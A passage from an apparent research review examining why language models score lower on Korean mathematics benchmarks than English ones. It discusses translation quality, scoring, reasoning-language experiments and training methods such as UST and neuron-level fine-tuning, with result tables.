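The usual way to avoid this is to ask for a plain number in a fixed format, but models don't always comply, and they comply less in some languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) asked models to box the final number with a standard typesetting command. The models did so in 94.5% of their German replies and 77.1% of their Marathi ones. The team gave zero to any reply without a readable answer, because they considered giving the answer as requested part of the task. This rule is defensible, but some of the resulting gap between German and Marathi may come from formatting rather than mathematics. The team also published the share of unreadable answers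 for each language, so readers can judge how large this effect could be.

Text recognition is another source of errors, because many Korean exams are only available as scans or PDFs. A program that misses the raised position of an exponent could turn 2¹⁰ into 210. Ko and colleagues checked the transcriptions for HRM8K, corrected errors and restored missing text. Any error they missed would probably have little effect on the language gap, because the English version is a translation of the transcription and the model would usually lose a mark in both languages.

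HRM8K may also have inherited faults from the English problems it translates. Its 1,319 problems from GSM8K are that collection's entire test set, including the first 250, which MGSM uses. HRM8K therefore contains the problem about Adrien and Lylah in both languages, unless someone corrected it. If the other GSM8K problems are unclear as often as the first 250, around 116 of the 1,319 would benefit from rewording.

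Problems originally written in Korean are not necessarily cleaner than translated ones. KMMLU, the large Korean test of general knowledge, takes its questions from websites where people post old exams. In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check the whole test set, and it flagged 7.66% of the questions. Some gave away their answers, which raised models' scores. Others were unclear, had no proper answer or contained faulty notation, which lowered scores. Most of the test is not mathematics, and GPT-4o will have made some mistakes, but the result suggests that Korean exam questions from the web need checking even when they are not translations.

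### Dollars or won?

A translator also has to decide whether to keep American names, prices and units. A strict translation keeps them, so the two versions differ only in language. Localisation replaces them with local ones, which makes the problem sound more natural.

Enevoldsen and colleagues localised their benchmark, which generates problems from templates in 15 languages. They changed currencies, units, cultural references and numerals, and treated two problems as equivalent if they required the same reasoning and operations. One of their reasons for localising was that English units in other languages "have been shown to inflate measured performance". They cite *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) for this, but that study changed currencies and the names of people and organisations, and didn't test units of measurement.

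Azime and colleagues started with human translations of MGSM problems into African languages and French. A program built around Google's Gemini replaced the English names and currencies with local ones, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Most models did worse on the localised problems, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell by up to 9%. The exception was a Gemma model, which scored similarly on both versions.

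The researchers also put the local names and currencies into the English problems. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B did better with the local details than with the American ones, while Aya Expanse 32B did worse. If unfamiliar details were distracting in themselves, all three models should have done worse here too. The effect seems to depend on the model and the language of the surrounding text, so it is risky to assume that keeping dollars makes a Korean test easier.

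Currency can matter in individual problems. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) describes a problem about filling a pool of 120 cubic feet at $0.1 per cubic foot. Almost all the models correctly answered $12. When the price was 0.1 Haitian gourde, models calculated as if it were 1 gourde, so their answers were ten times too high. Both problems were in English and required the same arithmetic.

Enevoldsen and colleagues made a metric version of their English problems and compared scores on the two versions using an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference lies within a margin fixed in advance. The average scores were equivalent to within one point. This result does not support the idea that feet and pounds inflate scores, though it covers only English.

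The same team found that checking the translation made more difference. They compared machine-translated Icelandic problems with versions that native speakers had reviewed, and the average scores were not equivalent within a one-point margin. Their benchmark also has a Korean version, but they left it out of their analysis because it is an unreviewed machine translation.

Prices are also hard to localise into Korean. If the translator changes only the currency, $12 becomes 12 won, worth about one US cent. A realistic price would be closer to 12,000 won, but then the numbers are larger and the model may write the answer as 1만 2천 원. The localised problem is closer to what a Korean user might ask, but it no longer tests the same thing as the original.

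Strict translation is better for measuring a language gap because it changes only the language. Localised problems are more informative about how well a model serves Korean users. Researchers who want to do both can follow the design of Azime and colleagues and test all four combinations of language and local detail. They can then easily distinguish a drop in performance that appears when only the names and prices change from one that appears when only the language changes.

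## Experiments that vary the input and the reasoning language

A sound translation and reliable marking make a language gap believable but don't explain it. The model may have misread the Korean problem or reasoned badly in Korean. Comparing a test entirely in Korean (K2K) with one entirely in English (E2E) can't distinguish between these causes.

Ko and colleagues also tested the same six models on HRM8K in an intermediate condition (K2E), with problems in Korean and reasoning in English.

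| Model | K2K | K2E | E2E | Gain from English working | Further gain from English problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.0% | 21.2% | 37.1% | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 41.3% | 51.1% | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.3% | 7.3% | 21.6% | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7% | 26.0% | 38.6% | −1.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.0% | 44.8% | 54.7% | −0.2 | 9.9 |
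| Average | 32.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 1.1 | 11.1 |

Switching the reasoning to English added about 1 point on average, and then switching the problem to English added about 11 more. Ko and colleagues infer that the models struggle mainly with understanding Korean, not with reasoning in it.

The experiment may understate how much reasoning in Korean hurts performance, because models don't always reason in the language they are told to use. Ko and colleagues noticed that models sometimes reverted to English or Chinese at very low temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), so they used a higher temperature. If some of the K2K reasoning was still in English, the K2K and K2E results would look more similar than they should.

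The averages also hide a big difference between the parts of HRM8K. This table breaks the two gains down by subset, averaged over the six models:

| Subset | Gain from English working | Further gain from English problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.3 | 21.9 |
| MATH | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| MMMLU | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| KSM | 1.7 | 3.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of word problems, the language of the problem accounts for the whole gap. On KSM, which consists of Korean exam and contest problems, reasoning in English accounts for more than a third of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B gained slightly more on KSM from reasoning in English (4.8 points) than from being given the problem in English (4.4). Both gains are small because the models' KSM scores are low. But KSM is the only subset whose Korean text is not a translation, so mistranslated Korean can't inflate the gain from the English problem.

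### The missing fourth condition

Ko and colleagues went from K2K to E2E by changing the language of the working first and then the language of the problem. They did not test English problems with Korean working (E2K), the intermediate step if the order is reversed. Without an E2K score, the 1-point and 11-point differences are hard to interpret. The table shows what two invented E2K scores would imply, both consistent with everything they measured.

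| | If E2K were 43.3% | If E2K were 33.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching the problem first | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Further gain from then switching the working | 1.1 | 11.1 |

In the first case, reading Korean is the bottleneck whichever language changes first. In the second, the model does well only when both languages are English, and the blame falls on whichever one the researcher happens to switch last. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

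interaction = (E2E − E2K) − (K2E − K2K)

It is zero in the first case and 10 points in the second.

*Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* comes closest to supplying the missing score. It mainly tests whether a short outline of the problem helps a model, but its baselines include Korean problems and their English translations, both with the reasoning in Korean. To keep the models in Korean, the researchers told them to respond in Korean and supplied an opening phrase, 좋습니다 ("good"). With this kind of prompting, 98.4% of replies to the English versions of MGSM problems were in the requested language across the five languages in the main experiment, and the researchers scored only those.

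The next table compares these results with those of Ko and colleagues. Each figure is the gain in points from giving the model the problem in English instead of Korean. The figures for reasoning in English come from HRM8K, and those for reasoning in Korean come from the newer study.

| Model | Grade school, English working | Grade school, Korean working | MATH, English working | MATH, Korean working |
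|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.1 | −1.2 | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4 | 6.3 | 17.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.7 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 2.9 |

Giving the problem in English helped every model, but most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to write its reasoning in Korean. This looks like a large interaction, closer to the second invented case than to the first. If so, difficulty reading Korean is only part of the explanation.

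The two studies differ in other ways, however. The newer one uses much smaller samples, of 250 grade-school problems and 500 from MATH. More importantly, the researchers produced its English problems with Google Translate instead of using the originals, and the translation may have spoiled some of them. Any mistake already in the Korean version of a problem would also carry over into the English one, so no model could gain from switching to English on that problem.

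### Translating first

Another experiment by Ko and colleagues helps answer this objection. They showed each model five example translations, had it translate the Korean problem into English, and then had it solve its own translation in English without seeing the Korean again.

| Model | K2E | Translate first | E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2% | 23.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
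| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.3% | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0% | 27.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.8% | 47.6% | 54.7% |

The method depends on how well the model translates. The smallest Llama model did worse with it than when working directly from the Korean. The shortfall from E2E shrinks from 17 points to 11 and then 7 as the Llama models get larger. In the Qwen family, it drops from 13 points to zero at 7B but is nearly 3 points at 72B.

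Qwen2.5-7B is the most revealing case because it did as well on its own English translations of the problems as on the official English versions, so it evidently could read the Korean. Yet it scored about 10 points lower when it had to go straight from the Korean problem to an English solution. It seems not to have fully used its ability to read Korean until the prompt made translation a separate step. Calling this a failure to understand Korean is a fair description of the score, but it is misleading about what the model can do.

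Results from the same model also make the Google Translate objection less convincing. On GSM8K it scored 66.4% in K2K and 79.5% when it first translated the question into English and reasoned in English, so the Korean text contained most of the information it needed. Translating the Korean into English added 13 points when the model reasoned in English but only about 5 when it reasoned in Korean, which suggests that reasoning in Korean is the more likely cause of the lower score.

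For Qwen2.5-72B the results point somewhere else. Here they are by subset:

| Subset | K2E | Translate first | E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| MATH | 77.7% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 32.7% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| MMMLU | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| KSM | 27.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Translating first closed the gap between K2E and E2E completely on KSM, but closed almost none of it on GSM8K and MATH. MMMLU, which Ko and colleagues describe as professionally translated, had no gap to close. Since GPT-4o can translate KSM's difficult Korean well enough to close the gap there, it should also be able to understand GSM8K's simpler word problems about notebooks and glasses.

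One explanation is that the Korean versions of some GSM8K and MATH problems are wrong, so no method that starts from the Korean text can recover the original question. About one faulty problem in twenty would be enough, which is in line with the error rate of GPT-4o's unreviewed Korean drafts in PolyMath. Another is that the model has memorized the English wording of these old and widely available problems. Either way, several of the points attributed to the strongest model's "difficulty reading Korean" may be unrelated to reading. Llama-3.1-70B, however, fell 15 points short of its English score on GSM8K even when it translated first. That is far more than faulty problems can explain, since Qwen2.5-72B solved 89% of the GSM8K problems in Korean.

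### A correct English version in the reasoning trace

Reasoning models' ordinary Korean scores are close to their K2E scores because their reasoning traces are mostly in English. Kang and colleagues (*Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) asked at which stage these models go wrong on Korean problems: understanding the problem, reasoning in English or writing the final response.

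One of their examples is a Korean problem that asks how much shorter a candle gets between 1 pm and 5 pm if it melts by 2 centimetres every hour. Qwen3-1.7B misread the word for candle, 양초, as a matchstick and "every hour" as every minute. It converted four hours into 240 minutes and arrived at 480 centimetres instead of 8, though its output included a remark that the result seemed like a lot. The multiplication is correct, so the failure is purely one of understanding.

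To measure how often such failures happen, Kang and colleagues wrote the start of the reasoning trace themselves. They inserted a first-person statement that the model understands the question as follows, then the benchmark's English version of the problem. The model continued from there, with the Korean problem still in the prompt. In a separate test, they looked for the answer in the trace instead of the final response, which catches cases where the model solves the problem but garbles the reply. They also combined the two methods.

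The effect of one repair can depend on whether the other is already in place, which is the same difficulty as in the Korean experiment with a missing condition. Here all four combinations are available, so Kang and colleagues could average over both orders. Economists call this a Shapley decomposition. For a given language, let *b* be the accuracy without any help, *u* the accuracy with the English version inserted, *t* the accuracy with the answer taken from the trace, and *v* the accuracy with both. If *m* is the model's accuracy in its best language, then

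- total gap = *m* − *b*
- understanding = ½ [(*u* − *b*) + (*v* − *t*)]
- final response = ½ [(*t* − *b*) + (*v* − *u*)]
- reasoning = total gap − understanding − final response

If the second or third line comes out negative, they set it to zero. Reasoning gets whatever is left over.

The table applies these formulas to the published scores of Qwen3-4B on the lowest level of PolyMath. Its best language was English, at 96.5%.

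| | Swahili | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| No help (*b*) | 29.3% | 90.7% |
| Answer from trace (*t*) | 31.7% | 89.6% |
| English version inserted (*u*) | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| Both (*v*) | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Total gap in points | 67.2 | 5.8 |
| Due to understanding | 58.55 | 2.8 |
| Due to final response | 2.25 | 0 |
| Due to reasoning | 6.4 | 3.0 |

Failures of understanding account for about 87% of a very large gap in Swahili, where the model lacked little more than a sentence or two of English. In Korean, they account for about half of a small gap. Kang and colleagues report that understanding matters less in high-resource languages. They conclude that it is the dominant cause overall, but this conclusion weights each language in proportion to its gap, so Swahili counts for far more than Korean.

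The Korean split is also fragile, because 2.8 points amount to only three or four of the 125 problems per run. Repeating the calculation for the other models in the study shows how much it moves around:

| Model | Korean gap in points | Due to understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.8 | 13.8 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | 2.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9 | 3.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.9 | 4.6 | 77% |
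| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 | 1.3 | 27% |

Pooling the five models gives a share of about 65%. Misreading seems to cause a good part of the Korean gap on easy problems, but a more precise claim would be unwise. On PolyMath's third level, where problems come from selective contests, Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% in English and 52.8% in Korean, and this gap of 1.1 points is too small to divide between misreading and other causes.

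### What counts as understanding or reasoning?

This method can't distinguish a model's misreading from a bad translation, because inserting the correct English version fixes both. If the Korean problem says "round up" and the English says "round to the nearest dollar", a model that reads Korean perfectly will fail without the English and may succeed with it. The formulas would count this as a failure of understanding. The audits of MGSM make this weakness more important, and at least a few such cases are likely because PolyMath's lowest level reuses MGSM problems.

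The "reasoning" part is equally hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% in German, which is lower than its Korean score, and adding the English version raised this only to 89.6%. By the formulas, nearly 80% of the German gap is due to reasoning. But the model reasons in English in both cases, and it is hard to see why its reasoning would be worse on a German problem when the prompt also contains a correct English version. The German errors in MGSM may be a better explanation, since the German text is still in the prompt and the model may sometimes follow it where the two versions disagree.

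The insertion itself may also lower the score. When Kang and colleagues gave the model English problems and inserted the same English text again, its score fell from 96.5% to 95.2%, a difference of less than two problems that may be chance. Still, with text inserted in both cases, the model scored 95.2% on English problems and 93.1% on Korean ones, a gap of 2.1 points. On that basis, the English version removes nearly two thirds of the Korean gap instead of half.

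The study explains only the difference between K2E and E2E, so its findings do not apply to reasoning in Korean. A model that had to show its working in Korean, for example to a pupil, could have a further problem that these experiments did not test for.

### Selective Translation

Kang and colleagues developed Selective Translation to correct misreadings without translating every problem into English. A small neural network uses Qwen3-4B's internal state at the end of its reasoning trace to predict whether the model has misunderstood the problem. If it predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the problem, and Qwen3-4B starts again with the translation at the top of its trace. The researchers trained the network on MGSM problems that were not in the test.

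Translating only the problems flagged by the detector, 19.3% of the total, raised average accuracy across ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. Accuracy was still 87.6% when the detector saw only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace, so misunderstood problems can be caught before the model finishes a long solution.

Swahili accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, rising from 29.3% to 81.3% with 86.4% of its problems translated. The Korean score rose from 90.7% to 91.5%, a gain of one problem in 125, with 5.9% of problems translated. The detector identifies Korean failures poorly because they are rare. The simpler policy of translating every Korean problem scored slightly higher, at 92.5%.

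Translating every problem lowered the Korean score of a different model, gpt-oss-20b, from 91.2% to 88.5%. The model may already have read most of the problems correctly, in which case translation could only add errors or distractions.

### Do models fail because they can't do the mathematics?

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They classified by hand the errors that a large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, made on translated problems from the 2024 AIME. In 11 languages, most of the errors were faulty logic or calculation, and few came from misunderstanding the question. In French, Russian and Thai, all were reasoning errors.

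This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because explaining all the errors a model makes in a language is different from explaining the extra errors it makes compared with English. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 problems wrong in English because the mathematics is too hard. In Korean it gets the same 20 wrong, plus five more because it misreads them. Four fifths of its Korean errors are then reasoning errors, but misreading explains the entire gap. On a test as hard as the AIME, most of the errors in any such count will have nothing to do with language.

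To explain a gap, a researcher should classify only the problems that the model solves in English and fails in the other language. Kang and colleagues come close to this by counting a problem as an understanding failure only if the model fails it unaided and solves it once the English version is in the trace. Repeating each test several times would also help, because a model may solve a hard problem in English on one run and fail it in English on the next.

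Both findings may be true. AIME problems contain few ordinary words, and Qwen3-235B is about 60 times the size of Qwen3-4B, so the larger model probably misreads less.

Skorobogat and colleagues use their error counts to argue more broadly that translated mathematics tests are a poor measure of how well a model handles languages. Across six versions of three large models, scores on the translated AIME correlated strongly with scores on a later AIME in English (a rank correlation of 0.94) but had almost no correlation with users' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies (−0.09). They propose instead having a model translate a passage out of English and back, then checking what has changed. Results on this test had a correlation of 0.94 with the users' ratings.

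The claim is plausible for raw scores, although six data points are very few. It applies less to language gaps. Subtracting a model's Korean score from its English score on the same problems removes much of the difference in mathematical ability between models, which is the reason for using parallel items.

### Does better translation mean better mathematics?

Kang and colleagues also measured how well their five models translated ordinary text into English. The correlation between this and performance on PolyMath's easiest problems was 0.951, about as close to a straight line as such data ever get. *PluraMath* reports only 0.45 for translation quality and mathematical accuracy, and its conclusion describes the two as not substantially correlated. The studies measured rather different things:

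| | Kang and colleagues | *PluraMath* |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10, including Korean | 18 underrepresented languages, without Korean |
| Models | Four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b | A selection from 27 models of many families |
| Translation measure | GPT-4.1's rating of how much meaning survives | Overlap with a reference translation |
| Mathematics measure | Score as a fraction of the model's best language | Accuracy |
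| Maximum length of reply | 32,768 tokens | About 2,000 tokens |

The choice of mathematics measure probably matters a great deal. A model may be much better at mathematics than at translation, or the reverse, and with raw accuracy this variation between models obscures the relationship between the two abilities. Dividing each score by the model's score in its best language removes most of that variation. Extreme cases also strengthen Kang and colleagues' correlation. Qwen3-1.7B scored 7.2% in Swahili and 90.1% in English, and a few data points that far apart will produce a high correlation almost regardless of the results for German, Korean and Japanese.

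The limit on length is a more serious problem. Reasoning models often need many thousands of tokens, and in *PluraMath* they frequently reached the limit, so the test partly measures brevity. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer in the required format only about a quarter of the time, even in high-resource languages. The limit may also explain why *PluraMath* found that general skill at following instructions was associated with better results, since a model that stops in time and puts its answer in a box will seem good at both following instructions and mathematics.

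*PluraMath* found that telling models to reason in English brought little improvement in most cases, as did giving them the problems translated back into a high-resource language. These findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that misreading is the main obstacle, because translation should then have helped a lot, as it did in Kang and colleagues' study. However, *PluraMath* used translations from NLLB, an older specialised system, while Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 or the benchmark's own English text. A poor translation can easily make a mathematics problem harder to solve than the original, and even a good translation does not help a model that runs out of tokens.

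The gain from working in English was also barely correlated with translation quality (0.11). A model that translates badly can't take advantage of working in English, and one that translates very well may already work in English unprompted. The largest gains might therefore come from models in between, and a correlation coefficient would miss that pattern.

### Making models reason in the user's language

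To follow a solution, a student needs working in a language they can read. Kang and colleagues cite three groups, led by Jirui Qi, Zheng-Xin Yong and Zhi Rui Tam, that in 2025 tried to control the language of the reasoning trace by writing its opening words. According to Kang and colleagues, methods for controlling the reasoning language often lower accuracy or require expensive training data. Qi's study is subtitled "Controlling Thinking Trace Language Comes at the Cost of Accuracy". Kang and colleagues avoided the issue by studying models that reason in English.

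*Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* gives some idea of the cost in Korean, though for an ordinary model instead of a reasoning model. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MGSM:

| | Own language throughout | English problem, own-language working | English throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 69.7% | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| Average of 19 low-resource languages | 34.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% |

In the low-resource languages, giving the model an English version of the problem raised its score by 24 points, which fits Kang and colleagues' results for Swahili, but the model was still 32 points below its English score. In Korean, the English version raised the score by about 5 points and left it more than 15 points below the English score. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to Google Translate errors, since the figure in the last column comes from a separate check with the original English problems.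 Even so, writing in Korean seems to lower this model's score more than reading Korean does.

An outline in English can recover a little of the loss. In the same study, the model first wrote a "skeleton" of about 120 tokens, listing the given information, the goal and the relevant concepts, without solving anything. It then worked through the problem in the user's language. When both the problem and the working were in Korean, an English skeleton raised scores by an average of 1.1 points across five models and three benchmarks, though it lowered the score in 4 of the 15 comparisons. It is unclear whether the English or the planning was responsible, because the Korean results don't include a Korean skeleton.

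Effective reasoning in Korean may differ from effective reasoning in English. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) studied reasoning traces written in the language of the question, in ten languages that did not include Korean. They measured 16 features of each trace, such as how often the model checks its work and how closely the text resembles the trace for the English version. Most features were associated with correct answers, but the association varied in strength between languages and sometimes reversed.

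Ki and colleagues then generated 32 traces for each problem and picked the best using one feature at a time. Choosing the trace closest in meaning to the English one was competitive, but for some models, choosing the trace whose steps contributed most to the answer worked better. Developers who reward a model only for resembling its English reasoning may therefore discard good solutions. Similarity to English is probably popular as a training target partly because it is easy to measure.

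## Training experiments on Korean mathematics

Unlike prompting experiments, which test a model as it is, training experiments change the model. The amount of change needed to close a language gap is a clue to what the model was missing. If a model stops failing Korean problems after a few hours of extra training, it probably lacked little, because a few hours is too short to teach a model Korean or competition mathematics. Extra training on mathematics can also improve a model's mathematics in general, so a researcher who wants to show that the gap has closed has to test the trained model in English as well.

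### Understand, Solve, Translate

Ko and colleagues had seen models do better on Korean problems when translation was a separate step, so they trained a model to do the translation itself. In their method, UST (Understand, Solve and Translate), the model reads a Korean problem, explains it in English, solves it in English, and translates the solution into Korean.

GPT-4o mini translated 5 million problems from a public English collection into Korean to make training examples. The training set combined the 50,000 problems that a scoring model rated highest with harder problems from a second collection. GPT-4o mini also wrote the explanations and translated the solutions. The set had about 130,000 examples, and training Qwen2.5-7B on it took 11 hours on four processors. The table compares the trained model with the original on HRM8K.

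| Subset | Original, Korean throughout | UST, Korean problem | Original, English throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.41% | 80.06% | 81.35% |
| MATH | 50.36% | 68.53% | 68.87% |
| Omni-MATH | 18.96% | 27.19% | 27.29% |
| MMMLU | 50.00% | 57.23% | 57.02% |
| KSM | 11.83% | 19.12% | 21.08% |
| Average | 39.52% | 50.43% | 51.12% |

Ko and colleagues describe this as cutting the gap from 11.6 points to 0.7. But the 0.7 compares a trained model's Korean score with an untrained model's English score. If UST also improved the model's English mathematics, the gap after training is wider than 0.7 points. The only English test they report after training is MGSM, where the score slipped from 90.8% to 90.0%. This suggests that training barely changed English performance on grade-school problems, but its effect on competition problems in English is unknown.

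The trained model also did no better than the untrained model did when prompted to translate first and then solve (51.8%). UST seems to have trained the model to do by default what it could already do when prompted. This is useful because UST needs about a third fewer tokens than separate prompts for translating, solving and translating back.

Ko and colleagues attribute the improvement to better Korean and a better link from Korean to English reasoning, because the model's MGSM scores fell in Swahili and Thai. But its Telugu score rose from 31.2% to 48.8%, even though the training examples contained no Telugu. Part of what the model learned must therefore apply to other languages, perhaps the routine of restating a problem before solving it.

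### Solving in Korean or in English

Ko and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, each on 50,000 examples, to find out which stage matters. All scores below are for Korean problems.

| Version | Explanation | Solution | HRM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | Korean | 15.95% |
| Untrained | none | English | 21.15% |
| Trained | none | Korean | 36.49% |
| Trained | Korean | Korean | 34.82% |
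| Trained | none | English | 43.30% |
| Trained (full UST) | English | English | 44.43% |

The biggest gain came from training the model to solve Korean problems in Korean. This more than doubled its score, bringing it within a point of the 37.10% that the untrained model scored entirely in English. Full UST beat that English score by more than 7 points, so the training must have taught the small model some mathematics, or at least how to set out an answer. The same may be true of the 7B model, which is another reason to distrust the 0.7 figure.

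Among the trained versions without an explanation, solving in English gave scores 6.8 points higher than solving in Korean. Adding the English explanation raised scores by only 1.1 points. The 6.8-point difference qualifies the prompting result, in which solving in English gained only about 1 point on average across six models.

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing one model with an average of six. With prompting alone, this 1.5B model gained 5.2 points from working in English, so training widened the difference only a little. Training also makes each version work consistently in its assigned language, which prompting doesn't always do. GPT-4o mini translated the Korean solutions in the training examples from English, and a model that learns from translated solutions may reason worse in Korean than one that learns from better examples.

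### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation is a way of training a small model, the student, on a stronger one, the teacher. Usually the student imitates solutions that the teacher has written. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own solution, and the teacher marks it token by token:

reward = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

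A token earns a positive reward if the teacher was more likely to write it than the student was. The trouble is that a teacher's preferences include habits of style as well as good reasoning. On-Policy Delta Distillation, which Heo and colleagues tested on English, Korean and Japanese problems, tries to remove them by using the teacher's base model, which is the same model before its developers trained it to reason:

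reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(base model's probability)

Suppose the student writes "Wait" before checking a step. If the teacher gives that word a probability of 20% and its base model 2%, the reward is log 10, or about 2.3, because the teacher picked up the habit while learning to reason. If both give "Therefore" 20%, the reward is zero. (These numbers are invented, and the full method adds two further adjustments.)

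The method needs only problems, without solutions or answers. Heo and colleagues used 100,000 problems, a third in each of three languages, and trained two Qwen3 models for 100 steps. The table shows the gap in points between English and Korean when the models reasoned at length before answering. Global-MGSM is a version of MGSM that includes Korean.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B before | Qwen3-1.7B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
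|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MGSM | 13.4 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| HRM8K: GSM8K | 12.1 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| PolyMath | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| HRM8K: Omni-MATH | 5.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| HRM8K: MATH | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| HRM8K: KSM | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| HRM8K: MMMLU | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The smaller model's gap narrowed slightly on six of the seven tests. On Global-MGSM it improved in both languages, but its error rate was still 2.9 times as high in Korean, down from 3.1 times. The larger model's gap showed no clear trend.

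Training raised the larger model's Korean score on KSM, whose problems were originally written in Korean, from 75.6% to 80.0%, slightly above its English score. On GSM8K, whose Korean text is a translation, the Korean score rose only from 91.6% to 91.8% and stayed about 4 points below the English score. Faulty translations would produce this pattern. The teacher model may also misinterpret the same sentences that the student does, in which case its grading couldn't correct the error.

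The 1.7B version that Heo and colleagues trained only on English problems scored 43.4% on KSM in Korean when it answered without a long reasoning trace, up from 13.9% before training. The multilingual version scored 36.5%. The English-only version therefore didn't need Korean training problems to improve on KSM in Korean. But on PolyMath, it wrote only 48.3% of its replies to Korean problems in Korean, compared with 90.5% for the multilingual version. It may have scored higher partly because it so often worked through problems in a language other than Korean.

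### A hundred neurons

A much smaller change produced a similar improvement. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, by researchers at the Korean institute ETRI, first describes a failed attempt to teach models to notice and repair their own mistakes in Korean. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards successful attempts. The model wrote eight replies to each problem. Each reply gained 2 points for a right answer or lost 2 for a wrong one, and gained or lost 1 more depending on whether it followed the required format. Training then made the replies that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

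This barely helped two of the three models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.1 points on Korean GSM8K and 0.2 on Korean MATH, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.4 and 0.2. The researchers suspected that the models weren't connecting Korean text to the reasoning they had learned in English, and looked for the parts of the models responsible.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. To measure how much a neuron matters for a given text, the researchers set its parameters to zero and recorded how far the layer's output moved:

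importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with it‖

They labelled a neuron Korean-specific if it ranked in the top 1% for every Korean text in their sample, which gave 300 to 500 neurons in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The name is a little misleading, because this definition doesn't exclude neurons that matter just as much for English. The researchers themselves describe the neurons as important for handling Korean input, not as responding only to Korean.

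They then switched off 100 neurons at a time and asked the models to correct wrong solutions to Korean problems.

| Neurons switched off | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.66% | 39.33% | 68.57% |
| Random | 34.61% | 38.99% | 73.97% |
| Korean-specific, middle layers | 26.91% | 30.77% | 64.38% |
| Korean-specific, early layers | 8.80% | 13.85% | 26.05% |

Switching off the early neurons was disastrous for all three models. This suggests that models do essential processing of Korean text before the middle layers, where the researchers think most of the reasoning takes place. However, the random neurons used for comparison came from the middle layers, so the experiment can't rule out that early layers are simply more fragile. Testing the models in English with the same early neurons switched off would have helped show whether those neurons are important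 for reading in general.

Next, the researchers trained only 100 of the early neurons, using about a thousand worked solutions that start in English, mix the two languages and end in Korean. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Korean GSM8K rose from 66.41% to 79.69%. UST had brought the same model to 80.06% by training all its parameters on 130,000 examples, and translating first had brought it to 79.5% with no training. The three results are within a point of one another and just below the English score of 81.35%. The model probably already had both the Korean and the mathematics but wasn't using them together, since such similar results would be hard to explain if it lacked either.

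The choice of neurons mattered less than the study's emphasis on them suggests. Training all of Llama-3.1-8B on the same solutions raised its Korean GSM8K score from 57.47% to 74.50%, and training only the 100 selected neurons raised it to 74.89%. Most of the gain evidently came from the solutions, which showed the model how to begin in English and finish in Korean. Training only the neurons had a clearer advantage in self-correction, with 43.17% against 40.99% for the whole model. The study did not include the natural control, which was to train 100 randomly chosen neurons.

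Reinforcement learning worked better after this preparation. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.9 and 3.2. On GSM8K problems that Llama had first got wrong, the share of replies in which it corrected itself rose from 4% to 60%. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since the preparatory solutions contained many corrections for the model to imitate.

### Do models work in English internally?

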